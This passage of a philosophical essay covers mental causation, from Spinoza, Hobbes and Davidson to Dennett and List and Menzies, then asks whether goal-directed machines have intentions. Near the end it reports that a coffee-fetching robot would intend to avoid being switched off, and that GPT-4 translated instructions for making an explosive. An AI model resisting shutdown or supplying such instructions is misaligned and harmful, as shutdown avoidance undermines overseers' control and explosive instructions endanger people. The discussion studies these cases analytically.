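| The new state sends signals to the legs, which turn | The walker has the idea of the body turning |

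Spinoza allows mental events to be explained by other mental events, and physical events by other physical events, but he does not allow either kind to explain the other. He therefore does not have to answer his own question about how much motion a mind can give a body, since on his view it gives none.

"She turned left because she wanted the cup" explains a movement by a thought, so it seems to break the rule. If it does, most everyday explanations of behaviour are illegitimate. But Noorloos points out that Spinoza sometimes explains things across the two attributes, and suggests that the rule may apply only to the most fundamental causal explanation. In that case, the everyday sentence is a convenient mixture of two accounts, either of which we could in principle give in full.

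The mental account is much harder to complete than the physical one. When surgeons passed a current through a patient's brain and the patient felt an urge to move an arm, the natural explanation was that the current caused the urge. Spinoza has to say that the current caused a state of the brain, and that the *idea* of the current caused the urge. But the patient's mind contained no idea of the current. Spinoza answers that an infinite intellect contains an idea of everything, and that each human mind is part of it, so the missing idea exists outside the patient's mind. Anyone who does not believe in an infinite intellect will find a gap in the mental account whenever something outside a person affects them, such as a blow to the head or the light from a chair. The physical account has no such gaps, which is a good reason to prefer materialism.

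### Judgement without a faculty

Descartes thought that a person has an idea and then assents to it by an act of will. In Part 2, Proposition 48 of the *Ethics*, Spinoza denies that there is a faculty of will. There are only particular volitions, each with a cause, and "the will" is a general term for them. He compares the will to stoniness, and sees no more reason to think that the will produces volitions than that stoniness produces stones. By "will" he means here the power to affirm or deny, not desire.

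Proposition 49 goes further and says that there is no affirmation in the mind beyond what an idea already involves. Spinoza argues from an example:

1. Nobody can affirm that the angles of a triangle equal two right angles without having the idea of a triangle.
2. Nobody can have the idea of a triangle without affirming this.
3. So the affirmation belongs to the essence of the idea and is nothing besides it.
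4. The example was chosen at random, so the same is true of every other volition.

Step 2 looks false, because children recognise triangles years before they learn the theorem. Spinoza could reply that their idea of a triangle is incomplete. Step 4 is harder to defend, because most judgements are not like theorems. The idea of a chair does not imply that one stands between the walker and the cupboard. Here Spinoza needs the more modest claim that perceiving a chair in the way is already believing that it is there.

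He defends this claim against the objection that we can imagine a winged horse without believing that one exists, and often suspend judgement about what we perceive, so assent must be a separate act that we are free to give or withhold. Spinoza replies that perceiving a winged horse is just affirming wings of a horse. A boy who imagined a horse and perceived nothing else would treat it as present. We doubt the winged horse only because we have another idea that excludes its existence, or because we see that our idea of it is inadequate. To suspend judgement is to notice this inadequacy, and so it is "a perception, and not free will". As evidence he cites dreams, in which nobody can choose to suspend judgement about what they seem to see, although we sometimes do suspend it when we dream that we are dreaming.

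Suppose the kitchen is dark and the walker sees a shape that could be a chair or a shadow. Descartes would say that the walker withholds assent. Spinoza would say that the walker realises the glimpse does not settle which it is. In both accounts the walker slows down and looks again, but Spinoza's account has the advantage of explaining why people cannot suspend judgement at will. With the light on, the walker cannot simply decide to doubt that the chair is there.

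Spinoza's account of doubt is incomplete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a child who learns that horses' bones are too heavy for feathers to lift. This idea conflicts with the idea of a winged horse, but each conflicts with the other, so the conflict does not explain why the child ends up believing the one about bones. Some commentators say that the more powerful idea is the one believed. Unless we can measure an idea's power before we know which idea is believed, this explains no more than saying that the will chose.

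Spinoza also considers a man who is equally hungry and thirsty, is equally far from food and drink, and perceives nothing else. He accepts that this man would die. Asked whether such a man is an ass rather than a man, Spinoza says he does not know. The case sounds absurd because real people are never so evenly balanced, and a slight change in the body would be enough to move them toward the food or the drink.

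### Purpose as appetite

Spinoza bases his account of purpose on a claim about all things. In Part 3, Proposition 6, he says that each thing, as far as it can by its own power, strives to continue in being, and in Proposition 7 he identifies this striving with the thing's actual essence. In the note to Proposition 9, he calls the striving *will* when we relate it to the mind alone, so "will" in Part 3 no longer means the power to affirm or deny. He calls it *appetite* when we relate it to mind and body together, and desire is appetite we are conscious of. He adds that we judge something good because we want it, not the other way round.

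The argument for Proposition 6 starts from the claim that only an outside cause can destroy a thing. A burning candle seems to be a counterexample, although Spinoza might deny that it is a single thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Spinoza's Psychological Theory* (2001) also objects that even if nothing strives to destroy itself, a thing might strive for something other than continuing in being. The argument is more convincing if this striving means only staying in the same state unless something interferes, as a moving body does in physics. But people do much more than that. Spinoza describes greedy people who think of nothing but money, and a person who gets up to make tea is rarely thinking about survival. Spinoza has to show how such desires derive from a striving to continue in being, and a principle of inertia does not explain this.

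His analysis of particular purposes does not depend on that argument. In the Preface to Part 4 he considers the claim that the final cause of a house was living in it. Hübner, in *Spinoza's unorthodox metaphysics of the will*, quotes his explanation that a man imagined the conveniences of domestic life and therefore had an appetite to build a house. This appetite is an efficient cause, but people treat it as a first cause because they do not know what caused it.

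By the same analysis, the walker's appetite for the cup of tea starts the walk, and that appetite has its own causes, such as thirst and the memory of earlier cups. The analysis also fits the mason better than anything Spinoza says about temples in Part 3, because the mason's plan and the appetite to carry it out exist before the first hammer blow. It tells us what sort of cause to look for, but it doesn't explain how a plan controls thousands of movements.

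### Whether Spinoza rejects all explanation by ends

Scholars disagree about whether Spinoza rejects all purposes or only God's. In the Appendix to Part 1 he calls all final causes "nothing but human fictions", and Jonathan Bennett took this to cover people's purposes too. Edwin Curley and Don Garrett think that Spinoza rejects only divine purposes. The Appendix supports them, since Spinoza also says there that people always act for an end, namely their own advantage. Curley and Garrett also read the striving to continue in being as directed at an end.

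Hübner argues that Spinoza rejected all ends, including those of human action. Spinoza held that the same laws govern people and the rest of nature, so he could not deny ends in the rest of nature and keep them for human action. The Appendix is about God, so the fact that it does not reject other ends proves little, and its statement that people act for ends may only describe how they see themselves. In her view, a thing's striving consists of the effects that follow from its essence, much as the properties of a triangle follow from its definition. The thing does not aim at continuing to exist; its essence cannot produce the thing's destruction, because such an essence would be contradictory, like that of a square circle.

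Some of this dispute is about words. Hübner does not count it as teleology when a mental state that represents an end produces an effect, but many people would say that a walker whose idea of the cup helps to produce the walk is acting for an end. The remaining dispute is whether the explanation depends on what the appetite is for. The passage about the house suggests that it does, since the man wanted to build because of what he imagined. Curley and Garrett therefore seem closer to the text on human action. But for Spinoza, a purpose is never the end of an explanation, because the appetite always has earlier causes.

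### How Hobbes and d'Holbach differ

Thomas Hobbes had already explained deliberate action without a separate will. In *Leviathan* (1651) he describes deliberation as alternating appetites and aversions towards the same action, and the will as the last of these before the person acts or gives up the idea. For example, someone might want tea, feel too tired to get up, and then want tea again and stand up. This last appetite is the will, and no further power has to approve it. Hobbes concluded that animals that deliberate have wills too.

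Hübner notes that Hobbes and Spinoza were both determinists, both stressed self-preservation, and both thought that we call things good because we want them. Hobbes also used the same Latin word, *conatus*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says he applied to the physical causes of desire. But for Hobbes, thinking itself is motion inside the body, which begins when outside objects press on the sense organs, so bodies explain thoughts.

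Baron d'Holbach defended materialism more bluntly in *The System of Nature* (1770). He thought that people had invented the soul because they could not see the causes of their own movements, and that those who distinguished the soul from the body had only distinguished their brain from themselves. He described the will as a modification of the brain that disposes it to act. In one of his examples, a thirsty man is about to drink from a spring when someone tells him that the water is poisoned. The man holds back, and believers in free will take this as proof that he is free. D'Holbach answers that the same wish to stay alive that made him want the water now makes him refuse it.

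This sounds like Spinoza's charge that people name the mind as the cause because they do not know the real one. But d'Holbach goes on to name a cause, and Spinoza would reject his answer as an account of thought. In the less quoted half of Part 3, Proposition 2, Spinoza says that the body cannot make the mind think, so someone who derives a decision from motions in the brain makes Descartes's mistake in reverse.

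D'Holbach thought that a complete physical description of the walk would explain everything, including the decision. Spinoza thought that it would explain every movement but no thought, and Descartes thought that it would leave even some of the movements unexplained. Spinoza therefore denies as firmly as any materialist that a mind intervenes in the body, but he is not a materialist. Van Cleve classes him as a dualist about attributes, because Spinoza treats thought and extension as equally basic.

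Materialists have to explain how motion could produce a thought, and Hobbes and d'Holbach did little to explain it. Spinoza avoids this problem, but he has to accept that thought is a basic feature of reality, with a complete chain of causes of its own. Materialists can cite the electrode studies as evidence that bodily causes evidently do produce urges, whether or not anyone yet understands how.

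### Ilyenkov's thinking body

The Soviet philosopher Evald Ilyenkov read Spinoza as a materialist of another kind. In *Dialectical Logic* (1974) he argued that there is one thing, a thinking body, rather than a body and its thought. Thought is something this body does, as walking is something legs do. A thinking body fits its movements to the shapes of other things. A hand can trace a circle and then a square by following their outlines, whereas a pair of compasses draws circles only because of how it is built.

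Ilyenkov used this reading against Descartes, because if thinking is an activity of the body, the body needs no separate mind to move it. He also used it against mechanical materialists who looked for thought in the structure of the brain. He believed they would not find it there, because thinking takes place in the body's dealings with the things around it. On his account, when the walker steers round the chair, the steering is itself thinking rather than the result of an earlier thought.

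Ilyenkov's account of purposive behaviour is attractive because it centres on the ability to adjust to circumstances. It is less convincing as an interpretation of the *Ethics*. Tracing a circle is a movement, and movements belong to extension. If thinking were a way of moving, we could explain it through extension, which Spinoza says we cannot do. Spinoza also attributes minds to bodies that cannot adapt their movements at all. Ilyenkov could cite the note to Part 2, Proposition 13, where Spinoza says that bodies able to do more things at once have minds able to perceive more things at once. But that note says that the two abilities correspond, not that they are the same.

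### Whether thought makes a difference to action

Spinoza holds that wanting the cup never moves the walker's legs, but also that the wanting and the bodily state are one thing, so the walk could not happen without the wanting. This identity of mind and body is supposed to keep thought from being as useless as the steam whistle to which Huxley compared mental states. An epiphenomenalist, by contrast, thinks the legs could in principle move just the same without the wanting.

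But then it is hard to see why Spinoza denies that the wanting moves the legs. Van Cleve illustrates the problem with someone who is frightened by seeing a dog. If seeing the dog is identical with a brain state, and seeing the dog causes fright, then a brain state causes fright. Spinoza accepts both premises but has to reject the conclusion. The same reasoning applies to the cup, since the decision to go left is a bodily state and that state turns the legs, so the decision turns the legs.

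Michael Della Rocca's solution is that in statements about causes, as in statements about belief, we cannot always replace one name for a thing with another and keep the statement true. Someone can believe that Mark Twain was a novelist but not that Samuel Clemens was, although they were the same man. Van Cleve objects that Della Rocca's account extends this restriction to statements about where bodies are, so an ordinary alibi would no longer be a valid argument: "The robber was in the bank at noon, and I was not, so I am not the robber."

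Another possibility is that events have effects only *as* mental or *as* physical. As a bodily state, the decision turns the legs, and as a thought, it leads to further thoughts. Spinoza writes in a similar way, but Van Cleve is not sure what it means for an event to cause something under one aspect but not another. Donald Davidson, who also identified mental events with physical ones, accepted the simpler conclusion that the mental event causes the movement.

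Noorloos argues that Spinoza can deny that mind and body interact and still allow other kinds of mental causation, and considers appetites as one possible source, since they belong to mind and body together. This would let Spinoza say that the walker's appetite for the cup explains the walk. It would also weaken his complaint against people who attribute actions to the mind, because they could reply that they meant the appetite. Spinoza would still have an answer to Descartes, because Descartes's will is not a bodily appetite.

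### Minds for pebbles

Spinoza's argument for matching every bodily event with an idea extends beyond human beings. In the note to Part 2, Proposition 13, he says that all individual things are animate, though in different degrees. Hübner concludes that, on this view, pebbles and light bulbs have appetites, and that Spinoza could in principle have written an *Ethics* of bees or of spoons.

Bennett suggested a reason for accepting that all matter has a mental side. Spinoza thought that everything has an explanation, so if matter had a mental side only above a certain level of complexity, something would have to explain why it began there and not a little lower. Materialists could answer that many properties depend on how parts are arranged. Water is wet, but nobody concludes that each molecule must be slightly wet. They can say this, however, because physics explains how the molecules together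 make a liquid. Spinoza denied that anyone could explain in a similar way how bodies make a thought.

The drawback of attributing minds to everything, as Spinoza does, is that the word "mind" then tells us very little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Margaret Wilson's worry that such an account may be unable to explain what is special about human reason and self-awareness. If a pebble also has a will, then having a will does not explain why the walker goes round the chair and the pebble does not.

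Spinoza answers that minds differ greatly in what they can do. A human mind is more capable than a pebble's because a human body can do more and retain more, and he says we must study our bodies to know how our minds surpass others. The advice is sensible, but his reasoning appears to explain a fact about minds by a fact about bodies, which his own principles forbid. He could say that studying the body only shows us where to look for a matching explanation in terms of ideas. He does not give that explanation for the walker, and physiologists have made far more progress with the bodily one.

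## Whether reasons still explain action once physical causes are known

Suppose physiologists could identify the physical causes of every step in a woman's walk to the cupboard. People would still say that she went there because she wanted a cup. Plato raised the question of whether such a reason would still explain anything, using the example of a man who stayed where he was.

In Plato's *Phaedo* (translated by Harold North Fowler, 1914), Socrates is in prison in Athens on the day of his execution. He tells his friends that he once heard someone reading from a book by the philosopher Anaxagoras, who held that mind arranges and causes everything. Socrates hoped to learn why it was best for the earth to be flat or round, but Anaxagoras explained things by air, ether and water. Socrates compares this to saying that Socrates does everything with intelligence, and then explaining that he is sitting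 in prison because his bones have joints and his sinews can bend his legs. He says the real causes are that the Athenians thought it best to condemn him and that he thought it right to stay and accept the penalty. Otherwise, he says, his bones and sinews "would have been in Megara or Boeotia long ago".

Plato's Socrates admits that he could not carry out his decisions without bones and sinews. He then distinguishes a cause from the conditions without which it could not be a cause.

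Socrates's argument is a good one against the anatomy of his day. Joints and sinews explain how he can sit, but he could have sat just as well in Megara, so they do not explain why he is in Athens. A modern physiologist, however, would also describe his brain, which would presumably have been in a different state if he had been about to escape. A complete physical account could therefore explain why he is in Athens rather than Megara. Philosophers disagree about what that would leave for his reasons to explain.

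### Reasons as stopgaps

B. F. Skinner thought that once physical causes were known, reasons would have nothing left to explain. In *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* (1971), as quoted by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, he writes that "autonomous man", the inner agent who supposedly controls behaviour, explains only what we cannot yet explain in other ways, and that "His existence depends upon our ignorance". Spinoza had said much the same about people who attribute an action to the mind.

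Skinner expected the environment, more than the brain, to explain the behaviour that people had attributed to an inner agent. To explain why Socrates stays in prison, he would have looked for a history of *reinforcement*, meaning consequences that made similar behaviour more likely. Socrates had stood firm before, in battle and when a violent government ordered him to arrest an innocent man, and people had admired him for it.

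In his review in The New York Review of Books, Noam Chomsky separates what Skinner claims scientists have discovered from what Skinner claims they are bound to discover. Skinner's statement that the environment will take over the functions of autonomous man "one by one" is a prediction, and Popper would have called it another promise about future discoveries.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1978), in *Skinner Skinned*, thinks that Skinner combined a good point with a mistake. The good point is that explaining an action by reasons presupposes intelligence. If we say that Tom takes the uptown bus because he wants to go to Macy's and believes that Macy's is uptown, we assume that he can infer which bus to take, so we haven't explained what makes him intelligent. Similarly, if a designer said that a chess computer chose its move because it recognised that its opponent could not counterattack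 without losing a rook, we would still want to know how a machine can recognise anything. Psychologists therefore need explanations that go beyond beliefs and desires.

Skinner wrongly concluded that explanations in terms of beliefs and desires must be false. Dennett points out that geneticists made progress for years by treating a gene as whatever transmits a trait. When they found out what genes are made of, nobody concluded that genes did not exist. The atoms in an American flag have no colour, but the flag is still red, white and blue. If a computer cannot really multiply because it only adds very fast, then it cannot really add either, because it only opens and closes switches.

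A physical explanation sometimes shows that we were wrong to explain behaviour by reasons. The wasp seemed to be taking a sensible precaution when it inspected its burrow, until someone kept moving the cricket and it repeated the inspection forty times. Skinner thought all his explanations would expose mistakes of this kind. Dennett answers with a man who hands over his wallet at gunpoint although he has never been robbed before. Skinner has to suppose that the man had earlier experiences that were similar in whatever way matters, but he has no record of them and cannot say what the similarity is. This explains no more than saying that opium causes sleep because it has a sleep-producing power. We would have to class people with the wasp if they handed over their wallets only after training, and went on doing so when the robber showed them that the gun was empty.

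The same test applies to Socrates. He would be like the wasp if he would have stayed in his cell even after the Athenians had pardoned him and urged him to go home. In that case, his opinion about what was right would not explain why he stayed.

Dennett says we can tell that the wasp does not act for reasons because its behaviour has such a simple explanation. But simplicity seems the wrong criterion, because the weather is extremely complicated and nobody thinks storms have reasons. His wallet example suggests a better criterion, which is whether the behaviour changes when the reasons for it change.

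### The hat on the roof

Malcolm (1968), in *The Conceivability of Mechanism*, also thought that a complete physiology would leave reasons with nothing to explain, but he took this as a difficulty for anyone who expects such a physiology. In his example, the wind has blown a man's hat onto a roof, and the man climbs a ladder to get it. Malcolm imagines a theory of the nervous system that gives sufficient causes for every bodily movement except those due to outside forces. With some steps filled in, he argues as follows:

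1. The man's nervous system is sufficient to cause every movement he makes on the ladder.
2. So he would have moved in exactly the same way if he had not intended to get his hat.
3. If the intention had caused the movements, he would not have made them without it.
4. So the intention did not cause them, and the same is true of every other intention.
5. Nobody can have intentions that never affect behaviour.
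6. So if the theory is true, nobody has intentions.

Malcolm compares the case to a man who turns a doorknob just as a hidden electrical device opens the door. Once we learn about the device, we stop saying that the man opened the door. He thinks that if the theory were true, we would also have to stop saying that people move their own hands.

If nobody has intentions, nobody can assert anything, including that the theory is true, because asserting something is an intentional act. This is worse than the absurdity of saying "I am unconscious", because other people can truly say that I am. Malcolm concluded only that nobody could consistently assert the theory. He did not think this made it false, since the universe might have contained only creatures without intentions.

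Step 2 does not follow from step 1, because the intention and the physical cause need not be competing causes, any more than a hurricane and its moving air are. If the man's intention is a state of his brain, or depends entirely on one, then without the intention his brain would have been in a different state and he would probably have stayed on the ground. The device in the door is a bad comparison because it is not connected to the man's hand.

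Malcolm foresaw the reply that the intention is a brain state, and objected that it makes no sense to look for an intention's location in the brain. But something can depend on a set of parts without being located in any one of them. A car's top speed, for example, depends on the engine, the gears and the shape of the body, but it has no location in the car. In a postscript, Malcolm admitted that he had not really proved that a complete physical explanation is incompatible with a complete explanation by purposes, and he hoped to provoke a convincing defence of their compatibility.

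### Taylor and the pattern in the actions

Malcolm took some of his premises from Charles Taylor's *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964). Taylor held that when we say someone intends to do something, we partly mean that the person will do it unless something interferes. If Socrates had said he intended to escape but kept sitting in prison with the door open and nothing to hold him back, we would conclude that he had not intended to escape. Taylor inferred that no more basic law could explain why people do what they intend, because the connection does not depend on any further fact.

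This does not follow either. By definition, a poison tends to harm people who take it, so no experiment could show that poisons are harmless. But chemists can still explain how hemlock kills. In the same way, a physiologist might explain how the brain state that amounts to Socrates's resolve keeps him in his cell, even if we would not call it a resolve unless it usually had that effect.

In *Kathy Wilkes, Teleology, and the Explanation of Behaviour*, Noble (2022) recalls another objection, one he raised as a physiologist in 1967. Taylor's defence of purposes seemed to require that people's behaviour could differ without any corresponding difference in their nervous systems. Taylor denied this. Each piece of behaviour might correspond to a neural state, he replied, but perhaps only the behaviour would show a pattern that explained anything. Noble answered that the dispute was then about concepts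 and experiments could not settle it. Noble was probably right, but Taylor's reply also makes explanation by purposes compatible with a complete physiology, which Malcolm had thought impossible.

Grigore (2025) discusses a related proposal, that we explain an action by showing that the agent pursues the outcome despite obstacles, or would if there were any. The proposal also covers a body that keeps its temperature steady. This comparison supports the view that reasons and physical causes can both explain an action, since physiologists can explain how sweating cools the skin without denying that the body regulates its temperature.

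### Reasons as causes

In a 1963 paper, Donald Davidson pointed out that a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, but not for that reason. Suppose Socrates respects the law and also dreads going into exile at seventy. Either would be a reason to stay. If he stays because of the law and not because of the dread, his respect for the law must be related to his staying in a way that his dread is not. Davidson's explanation was that the respect caused him to stay.

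Davidson, in *Mental Events* (1970), then asked how a reason could be a cause in a physical world. He started from three principles:

1. At least some mental events cause physical events or have physical causes.
2. If one event causes another, a strict law covers them.
3. No strict laws allow us to predict or explain mental events.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* explains that the first two principles imply that strict laws cover the interaction between mental and physical events, which seems to contradict the third. Davidson replies that one event causes another however we describe them, but a law covers them only under certain descriptions. For example, "the eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79" and "the cause of the destruction of Pompeii" refer to the same event, but no volcanologist would look for laws about causes of the destruction of Pompeii.

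On Davidson's argument, Socrates' decision caused his body to stay in the cell, so a strict law covers the two events. That law cannot be stated in terms of decisions, so it must cover the decision under another description, which has to be physical. The decision is therefore a physical event. Davidson reaches this conclusion without claiming that every decision of the same kind is the same kind of brain event. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* traces the roots of his view to Spinoza, who identified the decision with a bodily appetite.

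To support the third principle, Davidson considered how we might define a belief in terms of behaviour. We could say that a man believes there is life on Mars if he says "yes" when someone asks him. But this works only if he understands English, says "yes" intentionally and is responding to what the question means. Each time we repair the definition, we need another mental condition. Davidson did not consider this a proof, and he assumed the first two principles, so his conclusion is only as secure as they are.

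Jaegwon Kim and other critics object that Davidson makes the mental side of an event useless. A soprano's high note may shatter a glass, but the meaning of the word she is singing does not. If strict laws cover Socrates's decision only as a physical event, the fact that it was a decision about what is right seems equally irrelevant. Davidson answered that events are causes and that asking which of their features does the causing is a mistake. He also held that two events cannot differ mentally without differing physically, so if Socrates had decided otherwise, something in his brain would have been different too. This is a fair answer to the charge that his decision made no difference. But it doesn't explain why we learn more about his staying from hearing that he thought it right than from hearing that the cause was an event Plato wrote about, although both descriptions may be true of the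 same event.

### Patterns a physicist would miss

Dennett has a better explanation of what we learn from reasons. Taking the *intentional stance* towards something means treating it as having beliefs and desires, and predicting that it will do what is rational given them. In *Skinner Skinned* he imagines two chess programs that can learn from experience playing each other all night, with nobody recording the games. In the morning, a psychologist who predicts moves from past rewards has no history to work from, but a chess player can still predict many of the moves by assuming that the programs want to win and working out which moves are best.

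In "Real Patterns" (1991) Dennett argued that beliefs and desires pick out something real that such predictions depend on. He counted a pattern as real if it allows the data to be described more briefly than by listing every item. For example, a row of 1,000 squares might alternate between black and white except for ten mistakes. Listing every colour takes 1,000 binary digits. Ten digits are enough to identify any one square, so stating the rule and the positions of the ten mistakes takes little more than 100 digits, which makes the pattern real despite its exceptions.

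Dennett also imagines Martians who can calculate the movements of every particle on earth. They watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors and correctly predict how his fingers and vocal cords will move. But he could have placed the order in countless other ways, with different movements and the same effect on the market. Martians who do not notice this have missed a pattern. They could also predict the vibrations in the air as Socrates refuses to escape. But they might not notice that he would also have refused if his friends had made the offer in a letter, although light from a page affects the body quite differently from the sound of a voice.

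Critics think the intentional stance makes beliefs too easy to have. In *Dennett's Ark*, a review of Dennett's *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Johnson-Laird describes a paramecium, a single-celled organism that backs away when it bumps into an obstacle and then swims in another direction. We naturally say that it finds its way blocked and decides to change course, which helps us predict what it will do. But a few facts about the hairs that propel it would predict the same thing, so talk of decisions adds little. Such talk adds a great deal in Socrates' case, because countless different sounds and sights would lead to the same refusal and we know of no short physical description that covers them all.

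But a pattern can be useful without being a cause. A railway timetable briefly and accurately describes how trains move, and a passenger who knows nothing about engines can rely on it, but the regularity it describes does not make the trains move. Anyone who claims that Socrates's opinion was a cause of his staying therefore needs a further argument.

### What makes the difference

In *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle* (2009), Christian List and Peter Menzies try to supply one. They discuss research by Richard Andersen and colleagues, who recorded individual nerve cells in a part of monkeys' brains that helps to plan reaching. A computer program used the cells' firing rates to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for. It was right 67.5 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing.

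Many different patterns of firing in individual cells can produce the same overall firing rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monkey intends to reach for the fruit on its left whenever three cells average 40 impulses per second. On this occasion they fire at 30, 40 and 50. If they had fired at 45, 40 and 35 instead, the monkey would still have intended to reach left and would have done so.

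List and Menzies say that a cause is what makes the difference to an effect. In all relevantly similar situations, the effect must occur if the cause is present and must not occur if it is absent. We can apply both conditions to the monkey:

| Possible cause | If it is present, does the monkey reach left? | If it is absent, does the monkey still reach left? |
|---|---|---|
| The exact rates of 30, 40 and 50 | Yes | Sometimes, for example at 45, 40 and 35 |
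| The intention to reach left | Yes | No |

The exact firing pattern is sufficient for the movement but is too specific to meet the second condition. The intention meets both conditions, so on this account it is the cause. List and Menzies compare this to a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red. It pecks at a crimson card because the card is red, not because the card is crimson, since it would also have pecked at a scarlet one.

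This reverses the exclusion argument. Kim argued that the firing excludes the intention as a cause, whereas here the intention excludes the exact firing pattern. The result depends on facts about the brain. If any change in the pattern had stopped the monkey from reaching left, both the pattern and the intention would have met the conditions for being causes.

Shapiro, in *Mental Manipulations and the Problem of Causal Exclusion*, agrees that Kim's argument relies on a biased idea of causation, but thinks that List and Menzies put too much weight on whether the effect depends on how the brain realises the intention. The example also raises another difficulty, because the average rate of 40 is as physical as the three separate rates and meets both conditions as well as the intention does. The example therefore shows at most that the most detailed physical description is not always the one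 that identifies the cause, and not that the cause is anything over and above the physical.

Some philosophers also think that a cause has to produce its effect, as one billiard ball does when it pushes another, and not just make a difference to it. They say the particular impulses moved the monkey's arm, whatever would have happened without them. Perhaps both sides are right about different questions. Someone repairing damaged nerves needs to know what produced the movement, while someone trying to stop the monkey from taking the fruit needs to know what would have made a difference.

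Socrates's remark about Megara is a claim of this second sort. He would have fled there if he had held a different opinion about what was right, but he would still have stayed in Athens if slightly different nerve cells had fired.

### Where Spinoza's charge still applies

Suppose Socrates had said that his body was physically bound to run away and that a non-physical will held it back. He would then have been treating his will as a rival to the physical causes. Spinoza could have asked how the will held Socrates' legs, and how Socrates knew that physical causes were not enough to keep them still. If Socrates could not answer, then by saying "my will did it" he would only have shown that he did not know why his legs stayed still.

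Socrates' explanation, "I thought it right to stay", can be true even if his staying also has a physical explanation. It can describe the same state that a physiologist could describe in terms of nerve cells, but in a way that lets us infer what Socrates would have done if the jury had acquitted him or his friends had convinced him that the law allowed him to leave. His explanation could be false, since people often misreport their reasons, but the physiologist's description would not by itself make it false. Socrates himself may have meant something stronger, because elsewhere in the *Phaedo* he argues that the soul survives the death of the body.

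Socrates also wanted Anaxagoras to explain the earth's position by showing that it was best for the earth to be there. Spinoza's complaint about the stone that fell from the roof applies here. Socrates could say what would have changed his mind about escaping, but nobody had evidence that a mind had considered where to put the earth. If the earth had been somewhere else, an ingenious person could have explained why that was best.

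## Whether goal-directed machines have intentions

Machines offer plenty of evidence of purpose, because engineers build them to reach targets, but it is hard to say what this proves. If purposive behaviour does not need a non-physical will, a machine's lack of such a will does not show that it lacks intentions. Someone who says that a program cannot intend anything has to name something else that intentions require and the program lacks. But purposive behaviour alone does not show that a machine has intentions either, since brainless frogs and Ashby's homeostat do not need them to behave as they do.

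### Two sensors and two motors

In *Vehicles* (1984), the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined toy vehicles that look as if they have feelings and aims. One kind has two light sensors at the front, left and right, and two motors at the back, each driving the wheel on its own side. A wire connects each sensor to one motor. Braitenberg varied whether the wires cross and whether light makes the motors run faster or slower. Suppose a lamp stands ahead and to the left, so that the left sensor receives more light:

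| Wires | Effect of light on the motor | What the vehicle does | What it looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncrossed | Faster | Turns right, away from the lamp, and slows down as the light fades | Fear |
| Crossed | Faster | Turns left, towards the lamp, speeds up and hits it | Aggression |
| Uncrossed | Slower | Turns left, towards the lamp, and comes to rest facing it | Love |
| Crossed | Slower | Lingers near the lamp, then turns away and speeds off | Curiosity |

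In the frightened vehicle, the light might drive the left wheel at 6 centimetres per second and the right wheel at 4, so the vehicle curves to the right. Crossing the wires swaps the two speeds, and the vehicle curves left into the lamp.

The signals in the aggressive vehicle's wires depend on how bright the light is now, and nothing in the vehicle represents a destroyed lamp, although someone watching might say that it wants to destroy the lamp. If we put a sheet of glass in the way, the vehicle presses against it with its wheels turning, like James's iron filings. If we wreck the lamp but leave the bulb burning, the vehicle still charges. Braitenberg thought it much easier to invent such a machine than to work out its wiring by watching it, and observers who try usually imagine something too complicated. People also readily see minds in moving shapes, as Heider and Simmel's film of triangles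 showed.

### Telling an intended outcome from a side effect

An intention is a state that represents an outcome, is directed at bringing it about, and guides the choice of action. Braitenberg's vehicle lacks such a state, but we know this only because we know its wiring. We need a test to tell whether more complicated machines have one.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose one. An agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent, provided that the other action were guaranteed to produce the outcome too. In their example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car, as he knew it would. Suppose the insurer pays £20,000, the garage is worth £5,000 to Bob, and he does not care about the car:

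| What Bob does | Value to Bob |
|---|---|
| Burns the garage | £20,000 − £5,000 = £15,000 |
| Leaves it alone | £0 |
| Leaves it alone, but the insurer pays anyway | £20,000 |
| Leaves it alone, but something else destroys the car | £0 |

If the insurer were going to pay anyway, Bob would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If something else were going to destroy the car, he would still start the fire, so the loss of the car was a side effect. In symbols, Bob intends the outcome *o* of his action *a* if there is an alternative *a′* such that

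expected value of *a* ≤ expected value of *a′* with *o* fixed as *a* would have made it.

For the insurance this gives 15,000 ≤ 20,000, which is true, and for the car 15,000 ≤ 0, which is false.

People often act for several reasons at once, so the full definition also covers sets of outcomes. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good and to reduce her tax. Suppose the gift costs her £6 and each benefit is worth £4 to her, so giving is worth 12 − 6 = £6. If she were guaranteed one benefit anyway, keeping her money would be worth only £4, and she would still give. If she were guaranteed two, keeping it would be worth £8, and she would stop. Ward and colleagues count an outcome as intended if it belongs to a smallest set of outcomes that would make the agent stop if they were guaranteed. Alice intends all three benefits because each belongs to such a pair, but she does not intend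 to receive the charity's newsletter, which she does not want and which belongs to no such set.

The definition has two consequences that matter for machines. The first is that an agent that intends an end also intends the necessary means, so if a robot intends to fetch coffee and must avoid being switched off to do so, it also intends to avoid being switched off. The second is that intentions depend on beliefs. For example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead, but he did not intend that death.

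Nobody can directly observe what a machine values or believes, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural test: they guarantee the outcome and see whether the machine changes what it does. They apply it to a program that learned to play the video game CoinRun with the coin always at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the program's character, it still ran to the far right, so it did not intend to get the coin. A program trained with coins in many places did change course.

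They also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. When a user asked whether to chew aspirin during a suspected heart attack, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it answered the question about aspirin. By this test, it had intended to get an ambulance to the user. In another case, GPT-4 translated some instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test wrongly implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. A more likely explanation is that the extra sentence drew the model's attention to what the text was about.

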